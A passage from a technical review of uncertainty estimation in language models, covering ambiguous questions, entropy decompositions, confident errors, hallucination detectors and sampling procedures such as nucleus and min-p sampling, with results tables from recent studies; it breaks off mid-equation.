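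The changes in the rejection ratio also need careful interpretation. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the 539 one-answer questions wrong, so its score on them depends on where a few errors fall in the ranking. Adding the unclear questions raised the share of replies counted as wrong from 5% to 53%. The ratio adjusts for overall accuracy, but the two scores still measure performance on different ranking tasks.

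Goloburda and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which reason before they answer. Token probabilities are not available for these models, so only five measures could be used. All five scored lower on questions with several answers, and also when unclear questions were mixed in. The smallest drop was in the score for GPT-5.4's stated confidence, which fell from 0.625 to 0.577 with unclear questions. Counting the distinct meanings among GPT-5.6's sampled answers scored −0.029 on questions with several answers, slightly worse than random.

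### Whether unclear questions have higher entropy

If ambiguity flattened the output probabilities, entropy would be higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. Three groups of researchers tested this on AmbigQA, a set of real search questions that human annotators labelled as ambiguous or clear. They measured how often a randomly chosen ambiguous question had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clear one, where 0.5 is chance.

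*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.49 to 0.50 for the entropy of three groups of open models. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports 0.54 for semantic entropy with Llama 3.1 8B, and similar scores for five other uncertainty measures. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) reports 0.57 for semantic entropy with GPT-4. These results suggest that ambiguity raises entropy at most slightly on this collection.

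However, the ambiguous and clear questions in AmbigQA concern different subjects. A clear question about an obscure fact can also have high entropy, which would hide a modest effect of ambiguity. Vashurin and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, with 1,000 matched pairs of reading passages. They removed key information from one passage in each pair and asked the same question about both. Entropy distinguished the incomplete passages from the intact ones with scores of 0.73 to 0.78, so missing information did flatten the output probabilities in this test.

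When a passage lacks the relevant sentence, a model may have nothing to base an answer on, much as when it is asked about a fact it never learned. An AmbigQA question usually has at least one familiar reading that the model can answer from memory. This difference could explain why only the incomplete passages had a clear effect, though the study did not test this.

The model's internal state contains more information about ambiguity than its output does. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, and these classifiers scored 0.71 or 0.73 on AmbigQA, depending on the layer.

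### Why entropy works when one answer is correct

Tomov and colleagues explain why entropy predicts errors well on ordinary trivia questions. If only one answer is correct, the aleatoric part of their equation, H(p*), is zero, and the epistemic part, KL(p* ‖ p), reduces to −log p(correct answer).

When a question has only one correct answer, high entropy implies that the model doesn't know it. With four possible answers and an entropy of at least 1.25 nats, no answer can have a probability above 0.5. That includes the correct answer, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.69 nats.

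Low entropy on an individual question doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since the model may be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose a model's average loss is 0.4 nats, and 80% of its predictions give one answer a probability of at least 0.99. When one of these confident predictions is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss is at least 4.6 nats. Such mistakes can therefore make up at most 0.4/4.6, or 8.7%, of all predictions, and at most 11% of the confident ones.

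This argument holds only if the average loss is measured on the same kind of questions the argument is applied to. A low loss on familiar questions limits confident mistakes on those questions, but not on unfamiliar ones.

### Why entropy alone cannot identify ignorance

When a question has several correct answers, entropy no longer indicates ignorance. As the earlier questions about type 1 diabetes and the fire triangle illustrated, a model can produce the same flat output whether its probabilities are exactly right or it cannot identify the correct answer. Sampling more answers would not distinguish these cases, because it would only estimate the same distribution more precisely.

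Tomov and colleagues prove that any output distribution p over K answers is compatible with both zero epistemic uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty of at least log K. If the true distribution equals p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the truth is instead the answer to which the model gave the least probability, the uncertainty is −log of that probability, which is at least log K because the smallest of K probabilities can't exceed 1/K. The range is 0 to 1.39 nats for an even split over four answers, and widens to 0 to 4.6 nats for a peaked output of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

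The result also applies to ensembles that measure how much several models disagree. If four models are each certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible. But if all four answers are correct and equally common, the average of their predictions is exactly right.

### MAQA* and AmbigQA*

To test this on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution over answers. They estimated it from how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia, using a language model to check that each passage contained the fact. For "the name of one princess in Frozen", they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting collections are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553.

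These collections test output variability. The researchers rephrased each question to ask for a single answer and explicitly set aside ambiguity that a follow-up question could resolve. So their results don't show how models respond to unclear prompts, even though AmbigQA began as a collection of ambiguous questions.

The experiments tested seven ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty on base and chat versions of three open models. The score is the probability that an estimate ranks two questions in the right order, so random guessing would again score 0.5.

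| Questions | Range over all methods and models | Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B base model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, treated as having one answer | 0.65–0.91 | 0.91 |
| MAQA* | 0.49–0.65 | 0.55 |
| AmbigQA* | 0.56–0.67 | 0.66 |

On questions with the most evenly spread true answers, many uncertainty estimates did worse than chance. A peaked output then indicates that the model has missed some of the correct answers, so low entropy goes with high epistemic uncertainty. Entropy was also less useful for larger models on MAQA*, where its score fell from 0.69 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.52 for the 27B version. Tomov and colleagues attribute the small model's higher score to its limited knowledge, which does produce flat distributions.

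In the chat versions, entropy fell to zero on most questions, even those with several correct answers, where the outputs should have been flatter. This is consistent with the sharpening that post-training causes on other benchmarks. Flat distributions can therefore explain only a limited share of chatbots' errors.

The scores depend on what we count as the right distribution. A chatbot that always answers "heat" when asked for one component of the fire triangle is always correct. But its estimated epistemic uncertainty is about 1.9 nats when measured against the Wikipedia frequencies, which are close to one third each for heat, fuel and oxygen. Someone who only wants a correct answer would not call that ignorance. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as training data grow, but they got similar results when they estimated the frequencies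 from two other text collections.

The comparison with TriviaQA is also imperfect, because Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous. They also note that the original MAQA study found entropy and agreement fairly robust when questions had several correct answers. That study asked models to list all valid answers at once, so a model did not have to choose among them.

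### Adding a label for ambiguity

The proof by Tomov and colleagues rules out methods that use only the output distribution, so a better method needs other information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried giving an error predictor a label marking each question as clear or ambiguous. They trained one small network to predict errors on clear questions and another on ambiguous ones, then combined the two according to the label.

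With Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, the rejection ratio for semantic entropy rose from 0.421 to 0.471 with human labels and to 0.513 with labels predicted by another small network. On TriviaQA, where the reference labels came from a language model, it rose from 0.641 to 0.673 with those labels and to 0.759 with predicted ones.

Predicted labels did better than the true ones, so part of the gain may not come from ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that a predicted probability carries more detail than a yes-or-no label. The probability might also reflect how difficult a question is. They chose some training settings using the same questions that produced the reported AmbigQA and TriviaQA scores, which could make the gains look larger.

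### Splitting uncertainty with clarified questions

Another source of information is how the answers change when the question becomes clearer. Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024 that one generate several clarified versions of a prompt, answer each one, and compare the uncertainty within versions with the differences between them. Lee and colleagues write this as

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + average of H(Y | x, c),

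where x is the prompt, Y the answer and C the clarification. The last term is the uncertainty that remains within each version. The mutual information I(Y; C | x) measures how much the answer depends on which version one asks.

An example from Tang and colleagues shows how this works. The question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" doesn't specify the film. Sterling Holloway did so in 1967 and Scarlett Johansson in 2016. Suppose a program asks about each film separately and gives both versions equal weight:

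| The model's answers | Within versions (nats) | Between versions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The right actor for each film | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both actors equally likely for each film | 0.69 | 0 |

In both rows, the output averaged over the versions is half Holloway and half Johansson, so its entropy is the same. Only the split shows that a clearer question would help the first model and more knowledge would help the second.

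The method can also detect ambiguity that the original output hides. If a model always answers "Sterling Holloway" to the unclear question, its answers have zero entropy. But if it names the right actor when asked about each film separately, the difference between versions is still 0.69 nats.

### What the two terms measure

Hou and colleagues called the uncertainty between versions aleatoric and the uncertainty within them epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that the uncertainty within versions doesn't necessarily come from the model's ignorance. Even a perfect model would spread its probability over the three correct answers to the fire-triangle question.

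One proposal divides uncertainty into three parts. The first, "specification uncertainty," is what a clearer question would remove. The second remains after clarification because the outcome itself varies, and the third comes from disagreement among several models. In principle, a system should ask for clarification when the first is high, abstain when the second is high, and improve the model when the third is high.

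The table gives their scores for separating unclear inputs from clear ones.

| Models | Damaged passages, entropy | Damaged passages, specification | AmbigQA, entropy | AmbigQA, specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B versions | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Gemma E4B versions | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Four different models | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The new term, specification uncertainty, helped most where entropy failed. It showed a similar advantage on photographs with either 10% or 30% of the image masked. On two collections, it identified the more heavily masked photographs with scores of 0.66 and 0.69, compared with 0.53 and 0.58 for entropy.

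The terms aren't interchangeable, however. Ordinary entropy scored 0.75 to 0.84 at predicting wrong answers to clear questions, while specification uncertainty scored only 0.53 to 0.72. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the clarifications and is much larger than the models that answered them, so some of the ability to detect ambiguity may come from its knowledge.

Lee and colleagues try to locate the words that cause the ambiguity. In their example, a man in a suit walks into a bank. "The man" could be a customer or a robber, and "the bank" could be a building or the side of a river. Deciding that he is a robber almost settles which kind of bank it is, so one can't just add up the reductions in entropy from clarifying each phrase. They instead use Shapley values, which average each phrase's contribution over all the combinations of other phrases that could be clarified first.

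With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, this method scored 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the method of Hou and colleagues and 0.57 for semantic entropy. The advantage disappeared when GPT-5.4-mini generated and grouped the answers: the new method scored 0.64 and the older method 0.65. On AmbiEnt, a collection of ambiguous sentences for testing logical inference, the new method scored 0.78 and the older method 0.55.

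Lee and colleagues also had a language model play the user and rewrite ambiguous questions that at least one method had ranked among the most uncertain. Before rewriting, the average entropy was about 0.375, so even these outputs were fairly peaked. Rewriting using the phrase scores reduced entropy by 0.039, while rewriting using the score from Hou and colleagues increased it by 0.063. The simulated user did not know what a real person had meant, which may explain why the changes were so small.

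### Clarifications that leave the question open

All these methods rely on the clarification to resolve the ambiguity. Tang and colleagues require a valid clarification to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. They treat two clarifications as equivalent if both lead to the same answer.

For example, asking who voiced the snake in "Disney's Jungle Book" fails the first condition because Disney made both films. If every generated version leaves both films open, a model that knows both casts may split its probability evenly between the two actors. The method then measures 0.69 nats of uncertainty within versions and none between them, and wrongly attributes the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge instead of an unclear question. Asking who voiced Mowgli in 1967 fails the other condition because its answer doesn't fit the original question about the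 snake.

Tang and colleagues also argue that ambiguity depends on the model. If a model has learned about only the 2016 film, it can give probability to only one answer, however many readings the question has. This could explain some of the confident replies to unclear questions.

The method asks a model to list possible answers, write a clarified question for each, and then answer those questions afresh. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. The resulting lists were scored by F1, which penalises both missing and spurious answers. On 100 carefully checked questions, GPT-5.4-mini scored 74.1 with this method and 63.9 with an adapted version of the method by Hou and colleagues. GPT-5.5 did better with the adapted method, scoring 77.9 compared with 68.9.

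The check can't catch an error that the model makes consistently. Tang and colleagues built the reference lists by testing whether the model could recover each known answer from a human-written clarification. This test resembles the check in their own method, so the comparison may favour that method.

### Rewording the same question

Unlike a clarification, a rewording should not change the answer. *Mapping from Meaning* found that the chat version of Llama 2 was sensitive to phrasing, which entropy measured on one wording can miss. If a model is certain of one answer for half the wordings of a question and certain of another for the rest, each output distribution has zero entropy, but the average of those distributions has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The formula for clarified questions also applies to rewordings, with the term for differences between versions measuring sensitivity to phrasing.

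One method that Tomov and colleagues tried similarly tests a model's certainty by suggesting a possible answer in the prompt and measuring whether the model changes its own. In theory, a model that has learned the correct answers should not switch to a wrong one. The method scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA*, so it didn't solve the problem of questions with several correct answers.

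Some rewordings also make a question more specific. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that rewriting underspecified questions made the answers more accurate. That improvement comes from supplying missing details, so it shouldn't count as evidence that models are sensitive to wording alone.

### Unclear requests in longer interactions

In a conversation, a model can ask about a missing detail, so uncertainty that can't be reduced within a single reply may disappear once the user answers. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the usual definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "contradict each other and lose their meaning" in interactive tasks. It instead separates uncertainty into ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how software selects the output.

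Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, applied a similar separation to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. He adapted two benchmarks, one for online shopping and one for simulated household tasks, so that half the tasks lacked necessary details. He prompted the agent to report its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. On the household tasks, the average F1 score across five models for seeking clarification at the right times was 73% higher than with one earlier method and 36% higher than with another. Matsnev's method gave the best results for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

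These agents reported their uncertainty in words, so the results don't show whether an unclear request flattened their output probabilities. The results do suggest that models can notice missing details when asked about them separately, which fits Su and Cardie's finding.

Lee and colleagues applied their phrase scores to simulated interviews between doctors and patients. In one interview, a patient described their phlegm as "pretty dark", which could mean either infection or blood. The method picked out this phrase, and the doctor's next question was whether there was blood in the phlegm.

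## Wrong answers with flat and with peaked distributions

On factual questions with one right answer, language models' wrong answers tend to come with flatter distributions than their right ones, so entropy helps to detect errors. But a sizeable minority of errors come with peaked distributions. One group of researchers examined errors on questions that a model can otherwise answer, and classed between 10% and 40% of them as confident, depending on the model and the measure of confidence. Most of the studies below selected the most probable token every time or nearly every time, so flat distributions can't have caused many of the errors in those studies by making the selection of a less probable token more likely.

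### Semantic entropy as an error detector

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. It became a common error detector after Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 paper. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), Phillips, Wu and colleagues tested how well it detects errors by seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the entropy from 32 answers to each question, sampled at temperature 1. They also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, which another language model judged as correct or incorrect.

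In 80% of random pairs of TriviaQA questions, where the model got one wrong and the other right, the one it got wrong had higher semantic entropy. On open-ended questions from MMLU, many of which require reasoning, the figure was 66%. TriviaQA suits the method because most of its questions have a single answer.

These scores measure a correlation. At a temperature of 0.1, sampling nearly always picks the most probable token. For example, if the top two candidates have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, it picks the first about 18 times as often as the second. The wrong answers were therefore mostly the models' top-ranked choices, and sharpening the distributions would have left most of them unchanged. More likely, a gap in what the model has learned both flattens the distribution and puts a wrong candidate at the top.

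### Entropy along a single answer

Generating 32 answers is expensive. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* instead uses the entropy of each token's distribution in a single answer. The method first collects token entropies from answers already labelled as correct. F(x) is the share of these reference entropies that are no higher than x. A new answer then receives the score

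√(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

Suppose two answers have the same mean entropy, higher than 80% of the reference values. The first answer contains one very uncertain token, with an entropy higher than 98% of the reference values. The second is more even, and its highest entropy is above only 85% of them. Their scores are 0.89 and 0.82, so the single spike makes the first answer more suspicious, even though the mean alone would not distinguish them.

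Across ten models and eight question sets, this score did better than other methods that use only the output probabilities of one answer, and about as well as methods that need several answers. The entropy distributions of wrong and right answers also differed in shape, even after the researchers removed the difference in the mean.

The paper proves that detection errors become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. But the proof treats token entropies as independent and assumes that wrong answers have higher entropy on average, so it does not cover confident errors. The guarantee is also weak for answers of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a threshold 0.5 nats above the average entropy of correct answers, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 63% for a 128-token answer and falls below 5% only after about 830 tokens.

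*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats each next-token prediction as a classification task, with the vocabulary as the set of labels, so that researchers can adapt methods designed to detect unfamiliar images. The paper reports that this approach detects hallucinations with strong accuracy on reasoning tasks, where other detectors do less well, using a single answer and no extra training. These results don't show that unfamiliar questions caused the errors, since a model can also make mistakes on common types of problems.

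### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, distinguished between errors that vary across samples and errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's wrong top-ranked answer. The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ. A score of 0.5 means a detector did no better than chance.

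| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Classifier reading the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on the repeated errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected them for their lack of variation. The result for token probability is more informative, because token probability played no part in the selection and is still much the same for these errors as for correct answers.

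The second model helps because different models rarely repeat the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B had repeated one. A model's own hidden states can be less useful. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the hidden states for one class of hallucination largely overlap with those for factual answers.

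Tan and colleagues also compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors were much rarer in larger models, but repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total.

Some of these errors may not be highly confident, because Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 and the only other answer has 0.1. All 15 samples would be wrong 83% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but only 21% of the time at a temperature of 1.

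### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model may give a wrong answer because it repeats a falsehood from its training data. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, excluded such cases by studying only questions that a model could answer. They generated six answers to each question, one by always picking the most probable token and five by sampling, and kept the question only if all six were correct. When they asked the remaining questions again after a new introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, some of the answers were wrong.

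They used three measures to decide which of these errors were confident: the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold at the value that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as confident.

With the child's introduction, about 20% of base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5. About 20% of the chatbot version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, which fits the overconfidence that post-training causes elsewhere. Gemma 2 27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

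An answer can count as "confident" here even if the distribution is fairly flat. If the first token has a probability of 0.55 and nine alternatives have 0.05 each, the entropy is 1.68 nats, but the answer would still pass the threshold of 0.5 for the base version of Mistral. The share at 0.9 is better evidence of peaked distributions.

These percentages also leave out errors on questions that the model can't answer at all, which are far more numerous. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), provides counts for a rough comparison. Llama 3.1 8B answered 15,829 TriviaQA questions correctly in all six attempts and failed all six on 7,356. After introductions resembling ordinary requests, it got 5.2% of the first group wrong, or about 825 questions. Errors on answerable questions were therefore about a tenth of the combined total. If 10% to 40% of them were confident, they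 would make up only 1% to 4% of all errors. Confident errors on the other 7,356 questions would add to that share.

The follow-up also tested whether the two groups differ. The researchers shifted the model's hidden states towards those typical of correct answers, which can help only if the model has stored the fact. Across three models, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on answerable questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors. The difference supports the distinction, although most errors in both groups remained.

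### Whether consistency is evidence of truth

*Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty are "just unsupervised clustering algorithms". These methods measure how well a model's answers agree with one another without checking them against the facts, so they cannot distinguish a wrong answer that the model gives consistently from a right one. The paper adds that the scores are sensitive to the settings researchers choose, and that researchers judge the methods by unreliable substitutes for the truth.

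Agreement can still be evidence of truth. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually calibrated over meanings on familiar kinds of question, so an answer that appears in 90% of samples is right about 90% of the time. The detection scores on TriviaQA also show that agreement is associated with accuracy, because they come from comparing answers with a reference.

This defence applies to large groups of answers. When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, one in ten is still wrong, and the agreement score can't be used to tell which. The defence is also weaker for chatbots and unfamiliar questions, where calibration is often poor. An outside check, such as a search for supporting documents, would add information that more sampling can't provide.

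### Right answers that come close

Models sometimes give a wrong answer even when the right one also had a substantial probability. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked for these cases in short answers from Qwen and Llama chatbots, always selecting the most probable token. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted name for the right answer. If the total was at least 0.2 but the model's answer was wrong, they called the error a commitment failure.

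The table gives shares of each model's wrong answers on 3,000 questions. The last column counts only the commitment failures in which the first token matched none of the accepted names.

| Chatbot | Wrong answers | Total of 0.2 or more | Total of 0.4 or more | 0.2 or more, wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,559 | 15.7% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,018 | 32.6% | 22.9% | 8.8% |
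| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,659 | 47.0% | 37.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 2,751 | 16.5% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2,117 | 31.5% | 22.5% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1,908 | 40.7% | 35.6% | 6.0% |

The thresholds apply to the probability of the right answer, so these figures are not shares of confident errors. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2, a wrong first token can have at most 0.8.

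In about four fifths of commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer and the error came later, as with "Adam Levine" in place of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" may have come entirely from "Adam Levine", so it doesn't show that the model assigned any probability to "Adam Smith". The last column avoids this problem and gives much lower figures, from 3% to 10% of errors.

In those cases, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen chatbot to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama chatbots. In most base models it stayed near 0.30, which suggests that post-training makes the distribution more peaked for wrong answers as well as correct ones. Even at 0.57, the other candidates share the remaining 0.43.

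Yeom and colleagues also describe how a spread-out distribution can cause an error even without random sampling. In their example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model assigns a total probability of 0.49 to tokens for the cathedral, split between "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). It assigns 0.312 to "Mos", the start of "Moscow", and the software picks "Mos" because it is the most probable single token.

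Splitting the right answer's probability among several spellings rarely seems to cause the error. When Yeom and colleagues grouped variants of the same token and picked the group with the highest total probability, they corrected about 6% of the wrong first tokens in two large base models and about 2% in the chatbot versions. In Qwen3.5 9B, the accepted names had an average total probability of 0.26 in these failures and 0.79 in the correct answers used for comparison. The right answer usually had less probability than the wrong one, even with all its spellings combined.

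### The selection margin

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined what happens inside a model before it produces the wrong first token. They gave eight open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) 500 questions from PopQA and tried to decode the right token from the middle layers. One method applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. They counted the right token as decodable if it scored higher than up to eight answers to similar questions, such as other people's birthplaces.

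With this method, the right token could be decoded in 23% to 42% of the failures. A trained classifier found it in 27% to 31%, while a control classifier trained on random labels found it in 10% to 15%. A third method gave 33% to 43%, but all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. Some information about the right answer is therefore present in many failures, though the methods differ on which ones.

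To explain why another token wins, Ruscio and Thompson compare two logits. The model's last layer produces a vector h, and each token v in the vocabulary has a fixed vector w_v. The token's logit is the dot product h · w_v. If a is the right token and b is its strongest rival, the selection margin is

M = h · w_a − h · w_b.

The right token ranks first if the margin M is positive. If M is −1.5, the right token has e^(−1.5), or about 0.22, times the rival's probability. The two could have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.81 in a peaked distribution, or 0.011 and 0.05 in a flat one. The same kind of failure can therefore produce either a confident or an uncertain error.

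Ruscio and Thompson then write h as the average vector over all the questions, h̄, plus the current question's deviation from it, Δh. The margin becomes

M = h̄ · (w_a − w_b) + Δh · (w_a − w_b).

The first term is a baseline that doesn't depend on the details of the question, and the second is specific to the prompt. Suppose the right city has a baseline logit of 6.0 and gains 8.0 from the prompt, while a more common city name has a baseline of 7.8 and gains 7.7. The prompt adds 0.3 more to the right city's logit, but the other city's baseline is 1.8 higher. The margin is −1.5, so the model names the wrong city.

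The baseline favoured the rival in 67% to 82% of failures. Baseline logits correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at about 0.5 to 0.57, so common tokens tend to start with an advantage. But the rival in each comparison is the strongest competing token, which would tend to have a high baseline even if the baseline had not decided the outcome.

Ruscio and Thompson's intervention is a better test of cause. They removed the part of h along a direction associated with token frequency, after which the right token ranked first in only 2% to 5% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in 0.5% to 2%. The advantage of common tokens therefore explains few of these errors on its own.

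### What the interventions recovered

In their main intervention, Ruscio and Thompson strengthened the part of h along the right token's vector to its median level in the model's own correct answers. They also tried setting the rival's support to the level typical of rivals in correct answers.

| Change to the final vector | Failures in which the right first token then won |
|---|---|
| Right token's support set to its usual level | 83–92% |
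| Rival's support set to its usual level | 3–8% |
| Both | 86–97% |
| Random change of the same size as the first | 0–0.6% |

The first result shows that more support for the right token is enough to change the outcome, but it doesn't show that weak support caused the error, since almost any token becomes the top choice if its logit is raised far enough. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't correct a model in use. Results varied more in Qwen3, a newer family, where the same change recovered 47% of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85% in the 14-billion-parameter one.

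The change can fail because the two tokens' vectors partly overlap, so strengthening one may also raise the other's logit. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate beforehand when the competing token would still have the higher logit, which was the case in 7% to 16% of failures in the eight main models.

When the researchers paired decodable and undecodable failures with similar starting margins, they recovered the right token 7 to 16 percentage points less often in the decodable ones. They treat this comparison as provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some records. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the model almost gave the decodable answers.

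Changes in prompt format provide stronger evidence about what decides the first token. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one format led to the right answer and another to a wrong first token. Copying the internal state from the successful run into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the network, made the right token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. In these few cases, the difference between success and failure was present before the last quarter of the network.

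Recovering the first token usually did not recover the whole answer. When Ruscio and Thompson strengthened the right token during generation, it came first in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. They changed the model's state only at the first step, so the model still had to predict the later tokens and could follow a correct first name with the wrong surname.

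## Sampling experiments: how weak candidates enter the text

When software samples from a language model's output, it sometimes picks a weak candidate, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with the length of the text. Both peaked and flat distributions contribute to the risk. However, recent tests on mathematics and knowledge questions found little difference between sampling methods at ordinary temperatures. Some of the most obvious failures, such as endless repetition, occur even when the software always picks the top candidate.

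### Five selection procedures

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Temperature sampling divides the logits by the temperature, then draws a token at random according to the new probabilities. Three other procedures discard the least probable tokens before the draw and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
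- Min-p sampling keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

The table applies each procedure to two invented distributions over five tokens, with entropies of 0.36 and 1.54 nats.

| Procedure | Peaked distribution | Flat distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.92, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.24, 0.20, 0.18, 0.08 |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
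| Temperature 2 | 0.65, 0.15, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19, 0.13 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.41, 0.32, 0.27, 0, 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.26, 0.22, 0.20, 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05, 0, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.24, 0.20, 0.18, 0.08 |

Top-k keeps a candidate with a probability of 0.01 in the peaked distribution but discards one with a probability of 0.18 in the flat distribution. The other two truncation methods adapt to the distribution's shape. Min-p, for example, has a cutoff of 0.046 in the peaked distribution and 0.015 in the flat one. A temperature of 2 hardly changes the flat distribution, but it raises the combined probability of the three weakest tokens in the peaked one from 3% to 20%.

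### How small risks add up

Suppose poor tokens have a combined probability of 1% at every step. A 200-token text then has a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of avoiding them all. If their combined probability is 5%, the chance falls to about 0.00004. Poor tokens can also enter most texts when the distribution is peaked. If the three weakest tokens in the peaked example are poor and every step has the same distribution, only about 2 in 1,000 texts of this length avoid them.

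This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but real risks cluster. If one prompt in ten led to a 10% risk at every step and the other nine carried no risk, the average would still be 1%, but 90% of the texts would contain no poor token. One poor token can also make later ones more likely, because the model then has to continue from a more unusual text.

### The unreliable tail

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to deal with what they called the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens whose low individual probabilities add up to too much. They used GPT-2 Large to continue passages from the web, generating 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method.

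The table gives the perplexity of the results, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the tokens was 1/12. The last column gives the share of texts that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
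| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling without truncation | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Text sampled without truncation was much less probable under the model than human writing. One such sample, which continued a news story about stranded whales, included a made-up animal called the "umidauda". Greedy decoding produced text that was far too predictable. Nucleus sampling produced text with perplexity closest to that of human writing, but perplexity measures only how typical a text is, not whether it is true.

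### Truncation as undoing smoothing

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explained where the tail comes from. The training loss leads a model to spread a little probability over the whole vocabulary. They write the model's distribution as a mixture,

p = λp* + (1 − λ)q,

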